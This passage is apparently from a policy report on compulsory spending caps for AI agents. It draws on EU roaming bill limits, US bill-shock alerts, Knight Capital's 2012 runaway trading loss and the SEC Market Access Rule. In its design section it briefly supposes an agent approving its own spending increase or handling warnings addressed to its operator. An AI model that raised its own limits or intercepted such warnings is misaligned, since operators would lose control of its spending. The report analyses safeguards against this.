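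Such a rule would also have to set who must prove what the instructions were. It could require the vendor to refund a disputed purchase unless the vendor showed that the customer had authorised it, since the vendor usually holds the full record of the run, as Citibank held the records of its cash machines. The American banks' $15,000 a year suggests that false claims might be manageable, but that figure is more than 30 years old and concerns cash withdrawals. A customer could give an agent vague instructions, then blame it for an expensive purchase they regretted. A vendor would find that claim harder to disprove than would a bank with a photograph of the person at the machine.

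## Phone bill limits in Europe and the United States

Card rules mostly determine who pays after a loss. In July 2010, the European Union began limiting one kind of loss in advance by requiring phone companies to cut off a traveller's mobile data when the month's charges reached €50. The United States addressed surprise phone bills with warnings but no cut-off. Together, these two approaches are the closest precedent for a compulsory spending cap on agents.

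### How a phone could run up a bill by itself

When a customer uses a phone abroad, the foreign network charges the customer's home company a wholesale price, and the home company then bills the customer at its own retail price. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 544/2009* (2009), some foreign networks charged home companies 30 times as much as those companies' preferred partners did.

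Phones could collect email and download software updates in the background while nobody was using them, and the lawmakers wanted this to stop unless the customer had agreed to it. A 200-megabyte update could have cost the home company about €200 at the wholesale ceiling of €1 per megabyte, and the law set no ceiling on the retail price. The customer might not learn of the charge until the bill arrived.

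### The €50 cut-off

From March 2010, phone companies had to offer a spending limit to customers who asked for one. From 1 July, according to the European Commission's *Telecoms* (2010), they had to apply a limit of €50 a month, excluding tax, to everyone who had not chosen one. The company had to send a warning at 80% of the limit and cut off mobile data at 100%, unless the customer asked to keep using it that month. Customers could also choose a higher or lower limit, or none.

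The lawmakers didn't cap retail data prices, because travellers could use Wi-Fi instead and price controls seemed premature. A regulator can also set a limit on the bill without working out what a megabyte costs to supply, and the same limit allows more use as prices fall. At the wholesale ceiling, €50 bought 50 megabytes in June 2010 and 100 megabytes a year later, when the ceiling dropped to 50 cents per megabyte, according to the Commission's press release *Digital Agenda*.

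Under the regulation's preamble, customers who reach the limit should stop both receiving the service and paying for it. By that wording, a home company that learned of the use too late would have to absorb the charge. Google, by contrast, bills customers for whatever they use before its Gemini project caps take effect.

The EU has kept the limit through several revisions of its roaming rules. According to ANCOM, Romania's telecoms regulator, the 2022 version keeps the €50 default and the 80% warning, and adds another message if a customer's monthly use passes €100. The *Retail Roaming Guidelines* (2026) from BEREC, the EU's group of national telecoms regulators, still refer to the limit. The limit matters less for travel inside the EU now, because the rules aim to make roaming cost the same as use at home.

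The early official statements don't show how much money the cut-off saved. Neelie Kroes, the commissioner responsible, promised "no more bill shocks", according to Comms Business' *No more bill shocks for using mobile internet abroad*. The European Commission's interim report (2010) describes the default as still to come, so it couldn't include data on the effect. Later figures would be hard to interpret because roaming prices were falling at the same time. The rule's sixteen years in force are better evidence that phone companies can operate a default cut-off than of how much money it saves.

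### Warnings without a cut-off

American phone plans usually charged a monthly fee for an allowance of minutes and an overage price for each minute beyond it. In October 2010, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed making companies alert customers who were using up their allowances.

Recon Analytics (2011), a consultancy, argued against the rule using data from 78,633 accounts. It said customers saved hundreds of millions of dollars a year by choosing plans that fit their usage, and that a standard alert could reduce choice. Paying overage can be sensible, since someone who goes $10 over once every six months pays less than they would on a larger plan that costs $5 more a month. But customers can still do this after a warning, so the argument is stronger against a compulsory cut-off.

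In October 2011, the US wireless industry promised to send customers free alerts when they approach their allowances for calls, texts and data, and again when they exceed them. The agreement took full effect in April 2013. Service continues after the alerts, and customers are still charged for any use above their allowances.

### Why a free warning could leave customers worse off

*Cellular Service Demand* (Grubb and Osborne, 2015) estimates that alerts would have lowered average consumer welfare by $33 a year if companies had been free to change their prices. The study used phone bills from 2002 to 2004, before companies sent such alerts, to estimate how people chose plans, made calls and learned from their bills. It then simulated what would have happened with alerts.

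A bill under these plans comes to

F + p × max(q − A, 0)

where F is the monthly fee, A the allowance, q the minutes used and p the overage price. With a 120-minute allowance and a price of 60 cents, a customer who has used 132 minutes but remembers 110 owes $7.20 extra without knowing it. Grubb and Osborne found that customers paid little attention to their past use, and also underestimated how much their calling would vary. That overconfidence cost them $76 a year.

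Companies can design their plans to profit from this mistake. Grubb (2015), in *Overconfident Consumers in the Marketplace*, describes a customer who will certainly use one more unit of a service but puts the chance at one half. If the company raises the price of that unit by a dollar and lowers the fixed fee by a dollar, the customer pays the same total, but the offer looks 50 cents cheaper. Low monthly fees and high overage prices therefore attract people who don't expect to pay overage.

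An alert tells customers who have lost track of their usage that their next call will cost money, and many then call less. The company loses overage revenue, so it raises monthly fees, includes fewer free minutes and lowers some overage prices. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing one price down makes another rise. Some customers then choose a worse plan than before because they misjudge what the changes are worth to them.

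University of Toronto Mississauga's *UTM professor explores impact of cellphone bill-shock warnings* reports that about 20% of users on mid-priced plans paid roughly $20 a month in overage, which averages $4 across all users on those plans. If alerts halved overage charges and the company raised everyone's monthly fee by $2 to replace the lost revenue, customers who had never paid overage would pay $24 more a year, and those who had would pay $96 less. The average bill would be the same, but people would make fewer calls, so customers as a group would be slightly worse off.

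At fixed prices, the alerts would have saved each student about $103 a year, so the whole loss comes from the companies' response. The $33 is a loss of welfare, which includes the value of calls that people gave up, although a university press release, *Cell phone 'bill shock' warnings can leave consumers worse off* (2015), implies that it is simply a higher bill.

I would not lean heavily on the exact figure.

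The October 2011 draft of *Cellular Service Demand* put the loss at about $25, and Jiang (2014) cites a 2013 version that put it at $2. All three versions found a loss, but its size depends on the details of the model. The bills also came from university students with a single phone company.

The waterbed effect also means that careless customers can subsidize careful ones. In one of Grubb's examples, half of a bank's customers avoid overdraft fees and the other half pay $100 a year. Competition forces the bank to return that revenue by pricing every account $50 below cost. The careless half still pay $50 more than their accounts cost, and that money goes to the careful half. An agent vendor in a competitive market could likewise use the income from runaway runs to lower prices for everyone, and a cap would then raise prices for operators who already set budgets.

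### When the result reverses

In a second simulation, Chen, Jiang and Syed Shah (2022) found that customers would gain. Their paper, *An Empirical Model of the Effects of “Bill Shock” Regulation*, used nationally representative data covering all the carriers. They found no cluster of customers who stopped right at their allowance, as many would if they knew their exact use, and inferred that people lose track of it.

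| Change per month | Prices stay the same | Companies change prices |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | +$53 million | +$132 million |
| Phone companies | −$117 million | +$175 million |
| Total | −$64 million | +$307 million |

In this model, companies respond by lowering monthly fees, allowances and overage prices, and the number of subscribing households rises from 41 million to 49 million. Consumers gain about $32 a year per household, almost as much as Grubb and Osborne estimate they lose.

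The main difference is what customers believe about their own use. Chen and colleagues assume that people misremember their use in any given month but are right on average, because they could not detect overconfidence in their data. Grubb and Osborne followed the same customers over time and found them overconfident. Much of the gain in the newer model also comes from new subscribers, and there would be fewer of them where nearly everyone already has a phone. Even the direction of the fee changes is uncertain, since Jiang had earlier predicted that monthly fees would rise by 39% to 45%, leaving light users worse off and heavy users better off.

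Companies can't always recover lost fees elsewhere. Grubb cites an estimate that fee reductions under a 2009 US credit card law saved consumers $12.6 billion a year. Neither phone study tested a cut-off like the EU's, which would reduce overage revenue more than an alert does.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

A phone that downloads an update in its owner's pocket is much like an agent working overnight, because in both cases software spends the money and the customer may find out late. Customers also tend to underestimate how much use can vary, and Bai and colleagues found a 30-fold difference between agent runs on the same task. The home phone company resembles an agent vendor because it has to pay another company for whatever its customer uses.

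The waterbed effect should be weaker for agents because wasted computing costs the vendor money. Suppose the vendor in the opening example refunds nothing and introduces a cap that works as well as its $200,000 control. Customers save an average of $75 a year in charges. To keep its profit, the vendor has to raise prices by $20 per customer to cover the cap and $37.50 to replace lost margin, which leaves customers $17.50 better off. If computing were free, the lost margin would be the full $75, and the vendor would have to raise prices by $95, leaving customers $20 worse off. Customers therefore gain if the cap saves more in computing than it costs to run and stops few useful runs.

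Another difference is that a phone customer loses something by cutting a call short, while an operator loses almost nothing when a stuck agent stops. Electricity customers also lose something when they cut back. In Jacobsen and Stewart's study of warnings about high electricity bills, the effects were largest among the heaviest users, but the overall benefit depended on how much people valued the electricity they went without.

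The EU limit protected business travellers as well, so the fact that many operators are businesses is not a good enough reason alone to leave them out. Setting the amount is harder, because €50 suits most people on a trip, while one agent account may normally spend $10 a month and another $5,000.

A roaming phone could run up charges as fast as some agents do. At one megabit per second and €1 per megabyte, it would have cost €7.50 a minute, slightly more than the $6-a-minute loop in the Gemini example. But the phone stops when its update is complete, while a stuck agent can continue all night, and an operator can start dozens of agents at once.

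This makes warnings much less useful. At $6 a minute, an 80% warning on a $50 limit leaves the operator 100 seconds to react. An operator who needs half an hour would have to be warned with $180 left to spend, which is more than the limit itself. The American approach would therefore do little for an unattended agent, while a cut-off works even if the operator is asleep.

A sudden cut-off can harm a business more than a tourist, but there are ways to soften it. BEREC says emergency calls must work even when a customer has run out of credit. Similarly, an agent could keep a small reserve for saving its work. Another option is to slow the service, as T-Mobile did in 2014 for customers who had used up their fast data. Slowing the $6-a-minute loop to $6 an hour would limit the cost of an eight-hour night to $48 and let a live application answer a few requests, but it wouldn't end the loop.

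### What a default cap would have to specify

A rule for agent accounts could borrow much of the EU's design, with some changes.

| Question | EU phone rule | Possible rule for agent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How much? | €50 a month before tax | A small fixed sum for new accounts, and a multiple of usual spending for older ones |
| What counts? | Mobile data used abroad | All metered use with one seller, across every key and sub-agent |
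| Who pays if the cut-off is late? | Customers should not pay past the limit | The seller |
| How does service continue? | The customer asks for it | The account holder approves a new amount |
| Who gets the warning? | The customer, on the device | A person, through a channel the agent doesn't control |
| What stays on? | Emergency calls | Stored data, and a reserve for saving work |

The approval step would have to require something the agent can't supply, such as a code from the account holder's phone. The rule should also require each approval to set a new limit, so that one approval at 2 a.m. doesn't remove the limit for the rest of the month. For the same reason, an automatic recharge or a good payment history shouldn't raise the limit.

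Warnings also need a human reader. BEREC notes that phone companies don't have to send their automatic arrival message to machine-to-machine devices, presumably because nobody would read it. A warning emailed to an inbox the agent manages could be just as useless.

Operators would still need a budget of their own, since an agent with keys to ten services, each capped at $50, could spend $500.

The EU's roaming rules apply to phone companies, so a similar default for model providers would need its own law or a voluntary agreement like the American one. A regulator could apply the default to new accounts first, then compare their bills, prices and wrongful cut-offs with those of older accounts. That comparison would miss any price rise that affected both groups, so the regulator would also need to start tracking prices before the rule took effect.

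## Knight Capital and compulsory limits on automated trading

A cut-off on roaming charges protects the person who would get the bill. Stock market regulators also limit what software can spend because a faulty trading program can move prices for everyone. In 2011, the United States began requiring brokers to check automated orders before sending them to an exchange. The brokerage Knight Capital still had no adequate check on one of its main trading programs on 1 August 2012, when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

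### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates that trading, describes the failure in its 2013 settlement with Knight, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The program at fault, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled the original.

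The New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written new code so that SMARS could take part. Knight meant this code to replace an old feature called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped trading once the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that, the old code had no way to stop, but nobody noticed because it was not in use. Hou and colleagues found similar unbounded loops in agent projects.

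Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept trading on orders it had already filled. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. In other stocks, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

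### Why nobody stopped it for 45 minutes

Knight's first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 emails that referred to SMARS and an error called "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, the unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At a steady rate, they would have passed that limit in less than a second, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the account growing at the opening. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

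Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made matters worse, because Power Peg then started on those servers too.

The DN42 operator lost money mainly because the charges took a day to appear. Knight's staff saw the problem almost at once, but the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute while they worked out what to do. Disconnecting SMARS before looking for the cause would have prevented most of the loss, as would an automatic comparison between the orders entering SMARS and the orders leaving it. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down when losses passed a limit.

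### Who paid

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six of the roughly 150 stocks that Knight's orders had affected, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange*. About ten years earlier, officials had been more forgiving and voided trades after Knight mistakenly sold a million of its own shares.

In response to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% in minutes and then recovered, the SEC approved rules that gave exchanges clearer standards and less discretion over cancelling mistaken trades. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, trades in a share priced at $25 or less had to be at least 10% away from a set trigger price to be cancelled. For shares above $50, the threshold was 3%. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from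 Knight's mistakes.

An exchange has less freedom to cancel a trade than a cloud company has to forgive its own bill, because cancelling a trade also takes away the other trader's gain. Much of Knight's $460 million loss was profit for traders who sold to it at high prices or bought from it at low ones, so the damage to society was smaller, but harder to measure. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

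Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. The shares fell 32% on the day of the glitch and 63% the next day (The New York Times, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, 2012), losing about three quarters of their value. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced a $400 million rescue on 6 August and acknowledged that the crisis had threatened its survival. The investors who funded the rescue received a 73% stake (Arab News, *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*), leaving the existing owners with about a quarter of the company. Knight lost $764.3 million in the third quarter, including a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position (Wagner, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, 2012).

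Knight reshuffled its executives and risk managers and had IBM review its processes, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*. Its settlement with the SEC (2013) added a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the trading loss, and required it to hire an independent consultant. By then Knight had merged with a rival, Getco.

### Why the threat of a huge loss was not enough

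Under Calabresi's test, Knight was clearly the least-cost avoider, because a second technician could have found the missed server in minutes. The stock exchange could also have helped by allowing more time, since it had won approval for its new programme only a month before the launch, as Gandel (2012) notes in *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*. But Knight paid almost the whole loss, and placing the loss on the least-cost avoider should produce the most care.

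Prevention also made financial sense. Brokers' highest estimate of the cost of a full set of checks was a little over $2 million a year. At $2 million a year, the checks pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of a $460 million loss by 0.43 percentage points.

Knight seems to have misjudged the risk, even after a smaller accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks ran a weekend test and mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other programs could also send mistaken orders. An operator makes the same error on a smaller scale when it responds to an agent's unexpectedly large bill by fixing one prompt.

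One failure cannot show that liability doesn't work. The SEC believed that most brokers checked orders in advance even before a rule required it, and fear of losing their own money is a likely reason. Knight was also breaking a rule in force at the time, so the case counts against regulation nearly as much as against liability.

### The Market Access Rule

That rule is Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, mainly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that this "naked" access accounted for 38% of daily share trading. In its example of the danger, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, which adds up to $720 million of orders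 if nobody notices for two minutes.

The rule requires a broker to set a limit in advance for each customer and for its own trading, and to block any order that would exceed it. The broker must also try to catch duplicate orders and orders with an implausible price or size. An order counts towards the limit when the broker sends it, because waiting for reports of completed trades may be too late. Some strategies cancel most of their orders, so a broker may count their orders at less than full value if it has a sound model of how many will be executed.

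A broker can divide a customer's limit among exchanges. With a $1 million limit and five exchanges, each gets $200,000, but the broker can't move an unused amount from one exchange to another. Dividing a run budget among sub-agents in advance has the same drawback.

The limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC reasoned that a customer that controlled its own limits would be policing itself. A broker may buy the software from someone else or use an exchange's tools, but it remains responsible for whether they work. Some brokers wanted the exchanges to do the checking, since an exchange could treat all orders alike. The SEC left the main duty with brokers, who are responsible for every order sent under their identifiers.

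The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's experience shows that this may achieve little. Its staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Five months before the failure, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, rather than that its controls complied, and nobody had noticed the error.

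Examiners now look for more than a signature on the certificate. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for certification. Mistaken trades have still occurred. In December 2012, Nasdaq cancelled trades in nine stocks after a series of errors in the minute before the opening, when Hewlett-Packard's shares briefly fell by 79% (Treasury & Risk, *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades*, 2012). Such incidents don't show how many others the checks prevented, so the rule's effect on the failure rate remains uncertain.

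### Kill functions and automatic brakes

Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, has explained that the firm doesn't have to connect all its systems to a single button.

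A kill function can't reverse completed trades, and somebody has to decide to use it. Knight's staff watched the positions grow without knowing which program was causing the problem, so they might not have used a kill function for some time. The requirement to trace each order could have helped them more.

Article 15 of the same regulation would have been a better fit for Knight's failure. It requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight was making almost 1,500 trades a second. If it had set the limit at 10,000, SMARS would have stopped after about seven seconds, with a loss of a little over $1 million at Knight's average rate of loss. The rule is similar to a step limit on an agent, except that a person must restart the system.

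Even with such rules, a warning that staff can dismiss is a weak control. Britain kept the EU requirements in its own regulation. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered $444 billion. A hard block in the bank's systems stopped $255 billion of that, but the trader could dismiss the accompanying warnings without reading them all. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and British regulators fined it £61.6 million in 2024.

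### The same duty for companies that give agents access

A similar rule for agents would require the company that provides access to enforce a limit before each paid action. For an operator with an API key, that company is the model provider. For a customer of a finished product, it is the agent vendor, which buys model access under its own account much as a broker trades under its own identifier. The limit would work like a strict run budget that neither the agent nor its software could raise.

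A compulsory limit on agents would work even if the operator were asleep or unable to pay a court judgment. It would also prevent most refund disputes, because the charges would never arise. Brokers complained that checks would slow their orders, which matters to firms that compete over thousandths of a second. A model call often takes several seconds, so the delay would rarely matter to an agent.

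The comparison is weakest on incentives. A broker takes on the immediate financial risk of its customers' orders, so a runaway customer can ruin it. A model provider normally earns money from a runaway customer, as long as the customer can pay. This difference strengthens the case for making the duty compulsory, but it also means the provider has less reason to care whether its controls work. A yearly certificate would therefore be a poor safeguard. A regulator could instead require each provider to run a loop against a capped test account every month and publish how much the spending exceeded the cap.

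### Cost, small firms and the missing systemic risk

The SEC estimated what its rule would cost an average broker.

| Cost | To start | Each year after |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, per broker | $51,000 | $47,300 |
| Legal and compliance work, per broker | $32,200 | $34,800 |
| All 1,375 brokers | $114.4 million | $112.9 million |

Several brokers thought these figures were far too low and put the cost of technology alone at $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its averages were low because most firms already had most of the controls. It estimated that a firm starting from nothing would spend about $270,000 on technology.

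Firms with little at stake could spend more on controls than they would lose without them. In the opening example, the control saved the average customer $75 a year in charges. At the SEC's figure of $82,100 per firm per year, a vendor would need about 1,100 customers for those savings to cover the expense, and twice as many if only the wasted computing counts. Agent limits may well be cheaper than trading controls, since a few lines of code can enforce a simple budget. Small vendors could also rely on a check built by the model provider, but only if the provider offers one for each of the vendor's customers.

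A fixed cost also favours large companies. It would take about 8% of the revenue of a vendor with $1 million in sales, but almost none of a large provider's. The SEC accepted that its rule might drive some small brokers to merge, but refused to exempt them because even a small broker can disrupt a market. That reasoning doesn't apply to a vendor with 200 customers who each risk a $500 bill.

The strongest objection to copying the rule in full is the lack of systemic risk. Most runaway bills hurt only the operator, who may have good reasons to accept the risk. A default limit that the account holder can raise or switch off, like the one on European phones, would deal with most of these bills. A limit that customers can't waive makes more sense for agents that trade shares or can send heavy traffic to strangers.

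A spending limit alone would not be enough for that second group. A $5 server could have overwhelmed a DN42 member's slow connection without coming near any sensible cap. The EU's trading rules deal with this problem by also limiting how many messages a firm may send to an exchange, whatever the orders are worth.
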